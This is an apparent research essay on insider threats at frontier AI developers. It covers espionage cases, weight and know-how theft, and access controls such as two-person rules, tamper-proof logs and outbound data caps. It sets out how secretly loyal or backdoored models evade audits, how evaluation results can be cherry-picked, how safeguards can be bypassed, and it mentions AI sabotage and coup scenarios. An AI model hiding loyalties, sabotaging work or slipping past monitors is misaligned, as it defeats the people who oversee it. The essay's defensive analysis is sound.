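Alfozan's motion for release quoted prosecutors as having "found no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors answered that their investigation was not over. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse had ordered him held in October as a flight risk, but on 24 November agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. Tse said the case before him so far contained "no spy story", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer in OpenAI case* (2026). The government moved to revoke the release the next day, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) gives 3 December as the hearing date. Alfozan's lawyer says he is complying with the terms of his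 release and will not flee.

If the allegations are true, Alfozan had to leave a recorder in the room because his job did not get him into the meetings, and somebody found it in about two days. Other people controlled the cameras that had filmed him. A member of the security staff might have had a reason to be in the room, or a say over the footage. The two days are weak evidence of how well such devices are detected, because the "personnel" who found the recorder could have been a security team on a routine sweep or whoever came to fix the television, and the public never hears about devices that nobody finds.

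*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers see the affair as an argument for tighter limits on what employees can access. Alfozan's alleged searches with the company's AI tool support that argument better than the recorder does. As with Hanssen at the State Department, an ordinary log-on seems to have been enough for Alfozan to look up things that had little to do with his work. The recorder is a weaker example because he already had no right to be in the room.

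### Recruits from the intelligence agencies

Corporate security staff, who guard buildings and people, control some of the records that counted against Alfozan. Developers have been hiring former intelligence and law-enforcement officers to do this work and to look for insiders. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has brought in people from US intelligence agencies to watch for "internal risk" among its employees, according to a Financial Times investigation relayed in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

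OpenAI has also advertised for a *Protective Intelligence and Threat Analyst* with intelligence experience and an *Open Source Insider Risk Investigator* who understands the threat from foreign intelligence services. Paul Nakasone, who once ran the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board, and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, is on Anthropic's national security advisory council. Board and advisory positions like these don't necessarily include access to logs or weights.

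Such recruits know how foreign services approach people, which few software engineers do, and a government has usually vetted them. They also know how investigators work. Peter Williams came to Trenchant from Australia's electronic intelligence agency, but his case is weak evidence about whether former officers are riskier than other recruits. Many companies in his line of business hire from such agencies, so a thief at one of them is quite likely to have that background.

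A recruit may also be using a false identity. Anthropic wrote in its pre-IPO filing that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on employees. The targeting by false applicants had already happened, unlike many of the possible risks that companies list in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Johnson (2026), in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*, also highlights Anthropic's admission that it has gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses" and may do so again.

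A planted applicant would resemble Montes, who joined the DIA to spy, while an employee who gives in to pressure later would have been honest when the company vetted him. The quoted passage doesn't indicate which jobs the impostors wanted.

### AI agents with privileged access

AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools, now do some of the work in these roles. Anthropic expects its insider-risk investigators to speed up their cases with Claude, its own model. OpenAI wants its audit leader to use AI in audit planning, testing and monitoring. An agent that analyses security logs needs read access to them. If it can also suspend accounts or edit alarm rules, it has the same privileged access as a member of the security team.

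In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argued in October that organisations should treat AI models as insider risks, because any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised", whether or not it is malicious. Nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights the way an engineer can trace a software fault to a line of code. So the controls on what a model can reach and do have to sit outside the model, where it can't bypass or tamper with them.

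Nadella wants models to show their reasoning but does not think this is enough, because a model's account of its reasoning may not be faithful. He therefore asks for tamper-proof evidence of every meaningful action, so that people can reconstruct what happened without relying on that account. He would also forbid any one model from controlling both a system's behaviour and the evidence used to judge it. Human organisations apply the same principle, called separation of duties, when they divide a sensitive task so that no one person can both do it and hide it.

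The comparison with human insiders is imperfect. An AI agent has no debts to uncover and no fear of prison. A developer can test it thousands of times before trusting it and halt it in the middle of a task, neither of which the FBI could do with Hanssen. But copies of one model share weaknesses. If two human reviewers each independently miss 30% of suspicious acts, together they miss 9%. Two copies of a model that miss the same 30% still miss 30% together, which is a reason to follow Nadella's advice not to let a model verify its own work.

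Malice is also a real concern. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) puts sabotage by the company's own models first among the threats it considers from autonomous AI. The company later raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, citing "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". It added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web.

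Microsoft sells cloud services and security software, so it would profit if customers came to trust the controls around a model more than the model itself, though that doesn't make Nadella's argument wrong. But he writes mainly for organisations that use models built by others. At a developer, the identity administrators, cluster engineers and security engineers who already have privileged access would run the controls outside the model. The more tightly those controls restricted the agents, the more would depend on the people running them.

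## What a trusted insider could steal, alter or conceal

Ames, Hanssen and Montes mostly stole information. An insider at a frontier AI developer could do the same. He could also change a model so that it served someone other than its owners and users, or conceal what he or the models were doing, leaving managers and regulators to make decisions based on false information.

### Stealing weights and know-how

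Model weights are valuable because they contain the results of the computing power, data and research that went into a model. According to RAND (2024), a US research institute, GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a stolen model would cost less than a cent per thousand words. Somebody with a copy of the weights would need only chips and knowledge of the model's architecture, which he might be able to infer from the weights. He could then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model had already leaked irreversibly, citing incidents at Meta and Mistral.

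An insider could also steal a developer's know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, whereas a technique helps him build many models. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who had reported this technique before its inventors published it would have helped his side improve every language model it trained afterwards, but his side would still have needed the chips, data and engineers to train them. A terrorist group could therefore probably do more with stolen weights, while a rival developer might prefer the know-how.

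Know-how is also easier to carry than model weights. Frontier weights take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to spot, and nobody could memorise them as Montes memorised documents. A training technique may fit into a few sentences, so one employee who knows it can be enough to leak it. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that some of the most important techniques could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

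Know-how goes out of date, so a spy who supplies it has to keep reporting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole all of a developer's methods on one day and learned nothing more would, after two years, need eight times as much computing power as the developer to reach the same performance. If a spy sent it an update every four months, it would never need more than about 1.4 times as much. Real rivals do their own research and read published papers, so the gap would be smaller. Still, a foreign intelligence service might gain more from a researcher who stays and reports for years than from one who takes as much as he can and leaves.

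Neither of the two best-known prosecutions of AI company engineers is about stolen weights. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was convicted in 2026 of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. In August a federal judge threw out part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), acquitting him of espionage but upholding the conviction for theft (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The ruling describes the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and finds too little evidence that Ding intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). If the conviction stands, it will show that even a disorganised thief could take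 valuable secrets from one of the world's largest technology companies.

In the other case, prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of hiding a recorder at OpenAI. Officials say the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI says that nobody took model weights, source code or customer data, according to Constantin's *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026). A second device allegedly turned up in an unattended bag on 5 October. If the allegations are true, the target was know-how, and a recorder suits that purpose because each meeting may reveal something new.

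### Altering a model

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to detect because the model does badly on performance tests, but subversion can be much harder to find. A subverted model may have a general political slant, or a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that sets off a particular misbehaviour. The most advanced form of subversion is a secret loyalty, where the model works on its own initiative for a hidden party, the "principal".

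Outsiders can try to corrupt the public data that developers collect for training, but they cannot be sure the corrupted data will get through the filters. Data for later stages of training is mostly private, so altering it usually requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders moderately likely to attempt such an attack and foreign states most likely, though a state may well act through an insider.

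The most alarming version of this threat is a coup. In the past, anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could do these people's work, so whoever secretly held its loyalty would no longer need their cooperation. They consider the leaders of AI companies most likely to attempt this, though a senior employee, a government official or a foreign adversary might also try.

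"AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, described putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing as very difficult at the time, because of the technical work involved. It predicted that this would get easier as AI improved. More capable models could hide a loyalty better, especially from auditors who had weaker AI or could not see the training data. AI systems would also take over AI research, leaving fewer people who might notice. A secretly loyal model that helped to build its successors could then pass the loyalty on, until governments and armed forces were using disloyal systems without knowing it.

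Each step is open to doubt. Governments would have to hand real power to AI systems, and detection would have to fall behind concealment. Davidson and colleagues accept that detection may keep up, and that other models might expose the first attempt. Security staff matter most at that first attempt, because the main obstacle in 2025 was the risk of being noticed, and part of their job at a developer is to notice unauthorised work on a model. A plotter who was one of them, or had the help of one, would be less likely to be noticed.

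Experiments support parts of this argument. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The three main models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new test conversations where the circumstances were right, and almost never for a different politician.

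Auditors then tested the models without looking at their internal workings. None of the five standard techniques exposed the loyalty unless the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then the highest success rate was 17%. Checking the training data worked better. In one sample of 100 conversations, a monitoring model gave seven its highest suspicion rating, and five of those were planted. The sample should have contained about a dozen planted conversations, so most did not get the top rating, but a single flagged conversation could be enough to start an inquiry. An insider who could choose which data the monitor read might avoid an inquiry.

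The results are less worrying than they first appear, because the models often did not act on the loyalty outside conversations like those in the tests. When an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the circumstances ran the conversation, the main models acted on the loyalty in 40–50% of cases. Models trained on more diluted data did so in at most 3%. Some of the apparent concealment may therefore be a loyalty that a model rarely acts on, which is hard to find but of little use to a plotter. Lamerton and Roger also did not test methods that look inside a model. A developer's own auditors can use these methods, and other researchers have used them to detect some hidden behaviours.

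Nobody has publicly demonstrated a model that looks for ways to help its principal in any situation. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods could produce one. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* suggests that this would be harder than planting a trigger, since the model would have to work out what helps its principal in unfamiliar situations. A commenter disagrees, arguing that a model already knows what the Chinese Communist Party is and roughly what it wants, so the model could follow a simple instruction to serve it. The commenter is probably right that knowledge is not the difficulty. It seems harder to hide the loyalty and to preserve it while other people keep training the model.

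In mid-2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf, but might soon gain them. Models have improved since, so the judgement that they lack these abilities may not hold for long.

The nearest thing to a real example came in July 2025, when people found that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for a machine-learning conference, cites the case as a warning. The case shows that a widely used model can defer to one person without telling its users, but not that anyone planted the behaviour.

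*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that deliberate loyalties should be easier to deal with than bad goals that models develop by accident. A developer could plant a loyalty in a test model and study the traces it leaves. A plotter who uses AI researchers has to give them instructions, which somebody can read. Models from different companies are unlikely to serve the same principal, so they can check each other's work, and a company can dismiss a plotter once it exposes him. There are also few likely principals, perhaps 25 important ones and at most a couple of thousand counting every technical insider.

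A short list of suspects helps less than one might hope, because Lamerton and Roger's auditors usually failed even when they had the right name. Reading the plotter's instructions is a more promising defence, but it fails if he runs the system that reads them. Checks between companies work only if several are at a similar level, but the post's own forecast is that one developer will pull ahead.

### Concealing the facts from decision-makers

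The FBI task force had hardly looked for a mole in the bureau, so its 1987 report was misleading even though nothing in it was falsified. An evaluator who didn't try very hard to find a dangerous capability could falsely reassure an AI developer's leaders in the same way, and they might never learn whether the evaluator was careless or dishonest.

He could also mislead them with genuine results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer will add stronger safeguards if a model completes at least half of 50 dangerous tasks. The model's true success rate is 55%, and its result on each task is independent of the others. A single run has about a 20% chance of scoring below half, but if he runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to about 67%. The reported score would match its transcript, so a manager would have to know about the other four runs to see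 anything wrong.

An insider who believed that a model should never be released might also exaggerate its dangers, and he might see this as honesty in a good cause. Montes spied from conviction, and financial checks would not expose an evaluator with a similar motive.

Most of the officials who relied on Montes's work could not easily have checked it. Once the DIA knew that she was a spy, it had reason to doubt anything she had written, whether or not she had ever distorted an assessment. A developer that caught a disloyal evaluator would likewise have to reconsider every decision that had relied on the evaluator's results.

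The developer would be better placed to do this because it can often rerun a test, while nobody can go back and observe Cuba in 1996. Retesting is less conclusive when the original result depended on how hard the evaluator tried to draw out the model's abilities. A second evaluator may get a higher score only because they are more skilled or have better tools a year later.

Suppressing an alert takes less work than skewing an evaluation. The investigator who receives the alert can call it a false alarm, as most alerts probably are. The FBI accepted Hanssen's story about the printer, but he had to persuade other people to believe it. An investigator handling an alert about himself or an accomplice might be able to dismiss it on his own.

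Delaying a report can be almost as useful to an insider as suppressing it. Anthropic dealt quickly with the unfiltered route to its models once it learned of it, but by then the route had been open for weeks. A quick response is little help if an insider can delay when the company learns of a problem. Even a day's delay could matter during a theft, whereas a report on an old and harmless fault could wait much longer without doing damage.

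The insider concealing something may be a leader. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Peter Williams had similar influence at Trenchant, where he supervised the investigation into thefts he had committed. Banerjee and Aarne also cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleanly in official emissions tests but polluted far more on the road. An AI model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would mislead regulators in much the same way. Volkswagen's deception served the company, however, while a lone evaluator who misled regulators would also be deceiving his employer.

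### What catching the insider can recover

The harms differ in how often the insider has to act and in how much his employer can put right after catching him.

| Harm | How often he must act | What catching him a year later can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Once | Nothing already copied, though it prevents another theft |
| Reporting know-how | Repeatedly, as methods change | Nothing already reported, but it protects later discoveries |
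| Altering a model | Perhaps once | A clean model, if the developer can find the change or return to an earlier version |
| Shading evaluations | At each important test | A true result, but not the decisions already made |
| Muting alerts or delaying reports | At each incident | Often the facts, if the logs survive, but not the lost time |

Reporting know-how to a foreign service and shading evaluations most resemble what Hanssen and Montes did. Both require the insider to keep his job and keep taking risks, which gives his employer more chances to notice. Suppose each act has an independent 5% chance of being detected. A researcher who reports every month for three years would have an 84% chance of being caught at some point, compared with 5% for a colleague who copies the weights once. Copying terabytes is more conspicuous than having a conversation, so the real figures would be closer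 together. But the developer has to catch the weight thief during the copying, whereas it can miss the researcher's first 20 reports and still prevent the next one.

Some of the old spies' damage was also sudden. Catching Ames in 1986 would have protected later operations but could not have taken back the names he gave the KGB at a single meeting in June 1985. Stolen weights could not be taken back either. But the CIA soon learned that something was wrong, because its sources began to disappear. A developer would still have its own copy of the weights, and might see no sign of the theft if a state ran the stolen copy in secret.

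Someone who made a model secretly loyal to a principal might act once and then leave the company, while the model went on serving that principal long afterward. Ames's spying ended with his arrest, but arresting this person would not by itself change the model.

Developers have better records than the CIA had when Ames carried messages out in plastic bags. Their data sits on systems that can log every access, and a reliable log could show which model a thief copied and when. This would not undo the theft, but the developer could warn the people most at risk and start fixing the weaknesses that the model might exploit. Logs help much less when an insider takes know-how by remembering it. They also don't help if no one reads them or if the thief can tamper with them.

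Stolen weights also lose value as newer models appear. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that less well-funded groups could often reproduce the leading capabilities a year or two later. On that estimate, a thief gains a temporary lead. The stolen model can still help with an attack just as well, but the theft adds little to the danger once anybody can get an equally capable model. However, the thief has this lead when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

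This reassurance weakens as models become better at AI research. A thief with enough chips could use a stolen model to develop a better one, and might no longer need a spy to keep sending him the developer's latest methods. Davidson and colleagues estimate a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone will produce as much progress as three years did at the pace when they wrote. If that happens, weights stolen at the start of those months would soon be obsolete as a product, but the thief could still use them to make the same progress himself.

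## Access controls that also bind administrators

A developer has to stop a theft of model weights while they are being copied, which is hardest when the thief runs the access controls. A rule that only approved staff may read the weights does little to restrain the administrator who grants the approvals. Some controls can also bind administrators, but only if the people who operate them cannot secretly exempt themselves.

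### RAND's security levels

The security levels SL1 to SL5, the usual yardstick, come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts, including security staff at frontier developers. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professional hackers who attack opportunistically. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. A developer at SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

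The table gives RAND's main requirements that would restrain an insider. Each level includes those below it.

| Control | SL3 | Added at SL4 | Added at SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | At most 100 with output-limited access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network and 20 able to make copies | No one person or pair can enter the protected site without further approval | Nobody, however trusted, works with the system alone |
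| Approval | Two people for changes to sensitive code; several, including a senior executive, for a full copy; no permanent access | At least 24 hours for others to block a change to the code that reads the weights | Several people for any data leaving an isolated network |
| Logs | Automatic alerts and manual sampling | Hardware that prevents editing; an alert on any unfamiliar behaviour | No addition |
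| Outbound data | A limit where staff can run their own code, for example 1% of the weights a year | A hardware limit on all connections combined, for example 5% a year | At most 50 GB a month from an isolated network |
| Keys and chips | Machines that hold weights or keys do nothing less secure | Confidential computing, when available | No way to recover a lost key |

These are rough benchmarks, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024 and expected reaching it to require help from the national security community. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's lead author, Nevo, later proposed a national programme to reach it.

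Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted some of SL5's requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft puts every system that touches the weights into a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of a network that itself has no outside connections. It also counts misaligned AI models as insiders, but leaves the controls specific to them for later versions.

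In an undated talk published as *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. That would put them a long way from access controls that also bind administrators.

### Two-person control

Under two-person control, an action takes effect only when a second authorised person approves it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a system. An employee who needs access to model weights proves his identity with a physical security key, writes a justification and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

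The system checks only that two accounts agree, and one person may control both. An identity administrator may be able to approve his own request by creating a second account and adding it to the list of approvers, or by resetting a colleague's credentials. The rule binds him only if it also covers changes to the list of approvers and to the rule itself.

RAND warns of simpler ways to bypass these controls. Code review software may include a "force submit" feature that skips the review, or an engineer may be able to open the files without the approved tool. An attacker who controls several employees' devices could also propose and approve a change overnight. The 24-hour wait at SL4 gives other people time to notice and block the change.

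Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the two-person rule with cryptography, for example by splitting a key into shares held by different people, so that no share works alone. An administrator can't remove the requirement for a second person by changing a setting, because he doesn't have the second share. For operations on the weights, the draft also requires that one of the two people belong to the most closely vetted group of staff.

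In 2025, Anthropic put "sophisticated insiders" out of scope for its controls, defining them as people who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. That definition covers everyone entitled to use the two-person system, so Anthropic was not claiming that its controls would stop a determined administrator. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company has since widened its aims to include insiders.

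### An illustration with 40 administrators

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has 40 administrators and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being corrupt. The chance that all of them are honest is 0.999^40, or about 96.1%, so the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 3.9%. If any administrator can copy the weights alone, this is also the chance that the developer employs someone able and willing to steal them.

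With two-person control, a thief needs a corrupt colleague. The chance that exactly one administrator is corrupt is 40 × 0.001 × 0.999^39, or about 3.85%, while the chance that two or more are corrupt is about 0.08%. The rule therefore appears to cut the risk by a factor of 50. The 0.08% figure slightly overstates the remaining risk, since two corrupt administrators might work for different people and never find out about each other.

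The weakness in this estimate is that it assumes administrators are recruited independently. A foreign service that has recruited one will soon know about the rule and have a strong reason to recruit a second. The first can tell it which colleagues are in debt or angry with the company, or approach them himself, as Marta Velazquez approached Montes. If the service succeeds in recruiting a second administrator one time in ten, the chance of a corrupt pair rises to about 0.4%, five times the earlier figure.

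One in ten may be too low. RAND asked its experts how likely various attackers were to succeed in bribing or persuading an insider at an arbitrary target. They put the chance at 60–80% for a leading state agency and above 80% for a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. These figures are rough averages of opinion, and they cover recruiting any useful insider, not a second administrator. Still, they suggest that a rate of 0.1% for each administrator is optimistic if a state has targeted the company.

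A thief may not need a corrupt colleague if he can deceive an honest one. Suppose an honest approver accepts a bad request one time in five. The risk is then 3.9% × 1/5, or about 0.8%, ten times the figure for corrupt pairs. If the thief can try five different colleagues without any of them learning that he asked the others, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. That brings the risk back up to 2.6%, two-thirds of what it was without the rule.

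Ames's meetings with Soviet embassy officials likewise had the approval of honest colleagues.

Thiergart and colleagues quote guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that advises rotating approvers to make collusion harder. A developer could go further and have the system pick each approver at random. A thief who chooses his own approver can pick an accomplice every time, but a random draw from the other 39 administrators would select that accomplice for only one request in 39 on average. Random selection is less useful against deception, since the next colleague may believe the same story. Showing each approver which of the requester's earlier requests were refused would help more.

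### What the NSA did after Snowden

The best public evidence on two-person control for administrators comes from the NSA. In June 2013, just after Edward Snowden's disclosures, NSA director Keith Alexander told a House committee that the agency had at least 1,000 system administrators and that a growing number of them were contractors (Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013)).

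The following month Alexander announced a "two-man rule". An administrator like Snowden could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and the agency would lock its server rooms and admit people only in pairs. Alexander warned that this would take time because some 15,000 sites needed fixing. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (Schneier, 2013) compared the case with John Walker's. Ashton Carter, the deputy defense secretary, also promised that administrators would have a colleague with them whenever they opened sensitive intelligence (The Independent, *NSA to tighten security in wake of Edward Snowden leaks*). Alexander planned to cut the number of administrators by about 90% too (ITPro, *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators in wake of Prism scandal*).

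Snowden would have found it much harder to copy files for ten months if someone who understood what he was doing had been with him at all times. The NSA drew up 40 security measures called "Secure-the-Net", and in 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven that dealt with privileged access. Sophos reports that the auditors visited four facilities between January and July.

They found that the NSA had fully or partly carried out four of the seven measures: planning a new model of system administration, counting the administrators, introducing two-person control over data centres and machine rooms, and requiring administrators to log in with two-stage authentication. The partial work left some large gaps. The agency had not consistently secured its server racks or finished introducing two-stage authentication for high-level administrators, and it had no detailed plan for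 completing the measures, according to Government Executive (2017).

The NSA did worse on the other three measures. It had not meaningfully reduced the number of privileged users or the number of people allowed to download and transfer top-secret data, and it had not fully installed the software to monitor privileged users (Schneier, in *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*). FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the agency did reduce its number of system administrators and sort them into tiers. These findings can both be right if many people with privileged access were not administrators by title.

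The NSA could not easily prove how much it had cut the number of privileged users, because it had not known how many it had before the leaks. It told the auditors it had lost the "manually kept spreadsheet" that tracked them, according to the Washington Free Beacon. The FBI had the same trouble in its 1986 mole hunt. A developer can avoid this by having someone other than the administrators count privileged users directly from the system that grants the rights.

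The NSA's inspector general found that in March 2018, nearly five years after Alexander's announcement, the agency still had not properly implemented two-person control at its data centres and equipment rooms. Sophos notes that the public version of the finding gives no details, so the remaining gaps may have been small. A developer has far fewer sites to secure, but customers and regulators still should not take its announcement of two-person control as proof that the control works.

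### Logs that administrators cannot rewrite

If two people collude, the log may be the only thing that exposes them. RAND asks even an SL2 developer to keep its logs in a system that lets people add entries but not edit them. If software alone enforces this, whoever administers the log store may still be able to delete it or, as Nickolas Sharp did at Ubiquiti, shorten the time it keeps entries.

For SL4, RAND therefore wants hardware protection. It suggests a data diode, a device that passes data in one direction only, between the working systems and a separate network that holds the logs. An administrator on the working side can send entries through the diode but can't change them afterward. Under separation of duties, different people run the log network, and they have no access to the weights.

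A system administrator can still block or falsify log entries before his machine sends them. A reviewer can catch blocking by investigating whenever a server that normally sends 1,000 entries an hour sends none. False entries are harder to detect, but copying a large amount of data also leaves traces in the storage system and the network equipment. The thief would have to falsify those records too, and other people may run those systems.

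The log administrator cannot steal the weights, but he can cover for somebody who does. An identity administrator is more dangerous, since he may be able to add himself to both the group that manages the logs and the group that can access the weights, undoing the separation between them. Any change to either group's membership should therefore be reported directly to the reviewers, through a channel the identity administrator does not control.

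Someone also has to read the logs. Nobody read the FBI's audit trail while Hanssen was searching the bureau's records for mentions of himself. The reviewers should be outside the team they review and report to a different executive. At SL4, RAND recommends an alert whenever an interaction with the weights falls outside a small set of familiar behaviours. Reviewers then either treat the interaction as a breach or add it to the set. An insider among them could add his own method of theft, which would then no longer trigger an alert. Adding to the set should therefore require a second approver at least as much as access to the weights does.

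RAND also suggests monitoring that most employees can't see, and decoys such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that nobody has a reason to open. Many experts believe that decoys don't work. Even if they do, they would be more likely to catch a curious researcher than the engineer who set them up.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of January 2027 for keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to analyse them for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. A model can read every entry, which no human team could do. But whoever writes the model's instructions could tell it to overlook their own conduct, and whoever receives its warnings could ignore any about themselves. Anthropic would need to assign those jobs to people other than the administrators whose work the model reads.

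### Keys in hardware

A developer can keep the key to its encrypted weights in a hardware security module, a device that encrypts and decrypts data without releasing the key. An administrator can't copy the key out, but he may not need to if he can configure the device to accept requests from a machine he controls.

The protection therefore depends on who can change the device's rules. A developer might require three of five key holders to agree to any change, and pick holders who don't share a manager. At SL5, RAND also rules out any way of recovering a lost key. A recovery process would give the administrators who run it another way to gain access.

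On an ordinary server, an administrator with enough rights can read the decrypted weights in memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this. The chip keeps the weights in a protected area that the server's operating system can't read, and it produces a signed statement of what program is running there. The key-management system checks the statement and releases the decryption key only to an approved program.

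A dishonest cluster engineer would then find only encrypted data on the machines he manages. But whoever approves the programs that handle the weights could still steal them by approving one that prints them out. RAND requires that people audit and sign the code in advance, and that the code can output only the model's answers. Developers approve new programs less often than engineers work on servers, so careful two-person review is worth the time here.

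RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important, though the versions for AI chips were not production-ready in mid-2024. By March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code. Commercial products also did not account for physical attacks, so they offered little assurance against a technician who had tools and time alone with the machine.

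Current systems also can't stop a thief from getting data out by combining operations that are each permitted on their own. Researchers have designs that might close this gap, but chip makers need years to build new security features, so developers have to ask for them early.

### Access that expires

RAND says that at SL3 nobody should have permanent access to the weights. People would have to renew their permission periodically, which removes forgotten access rights and leaves a dated request for each renewal. The identity system enforces the deadline, so its administrator must not be able to extend their own access.

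The contractors who reached Mythos Preview without its filters show why deadlines matter. According to The Next Web, they exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. If the key had worked for a few hours rather than several weeks, they would probably have had to exploit the flaw repeatedly, giving the company more chances to notice.

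Time limits on access help less against an insider whose job regularly requires it. He can request access for a legitimate task and copy data before it expires. Whether he has enough time depends on how fast he can transfer data out.

### Limits on outbound data

Model weights are far larger than most data that leaves a developer's secure systems, so a limit on outbound data makes them harder to steal. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025 on the secure environments that hold its weights. Its systems can block unusual outbound traffic. The company called the controls preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. Introducing the limits also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its detection of other problems.

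Thiergart and colleagues want a hard physical cap on how fast data can leave, set so low that stealing the weights would take too long even if every alarm failed. This only works if the weights are much larger than the data the developer legitimately needs to send out.

### An illustration with a one-terabyte model

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. RAND gives 400 KB an hour as an example limit for a server on which staff can run their own code. At that rate, copying the weights out would take about 285 years. At RAND's SL5 ceiling of 50 GB a month for an isolated network, it would take 20 months. The SL5 limit is looser because it covers everything that leaves the network, and several people have to review and approve whatever goes out.

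But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that a copy compressed to four bits per weight can still perform well, and that part of a model might be enough to be dangerous. It advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file. At a tenth, the longer of the two times falls to about 29 years and the shorter to about two months. A patient insider could wait two months, although he would still have to get the data past the reviewers.

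These figures assume the limit stays in place. Without it, transferring the full terabyte over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take just over 13 minutes. If one network engineer can remove the limit and later restore it, it protects the weights from everyone except that engineer and anyone who can use his account.

At SL4, RAND therefore recommends building the limit into the hardware, for example by using cables that can't carry more data. To raise it, someone would have to change the equipment inside the data centre, which is guarded and which no one may enter alone. A software limit can also bind the engineer if changing it requires two people and alerts a team he isn't on. Anthropic's published description doesn't state the size of its limits or who can raise them.

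Limits set for each site can also add up to a weak limit overall. RAND's example for SL4 is a limit of 5% of the weights a year across all of a protected site's connections. If a developer had 20 such sites, each with its own allowance, an insider with access to all of them could take a different 5% from each and have the whole model within a year.

Sometimes a developer has good reason to move a full copy of a model's weights, such as opening a new data centre. These transfers need the most scrutiny because a thief could use one to hide making his own copy. RAND's requirement that several people approve, including a senior executive, would stop an administrator acting alone but would be less effective against the executive.

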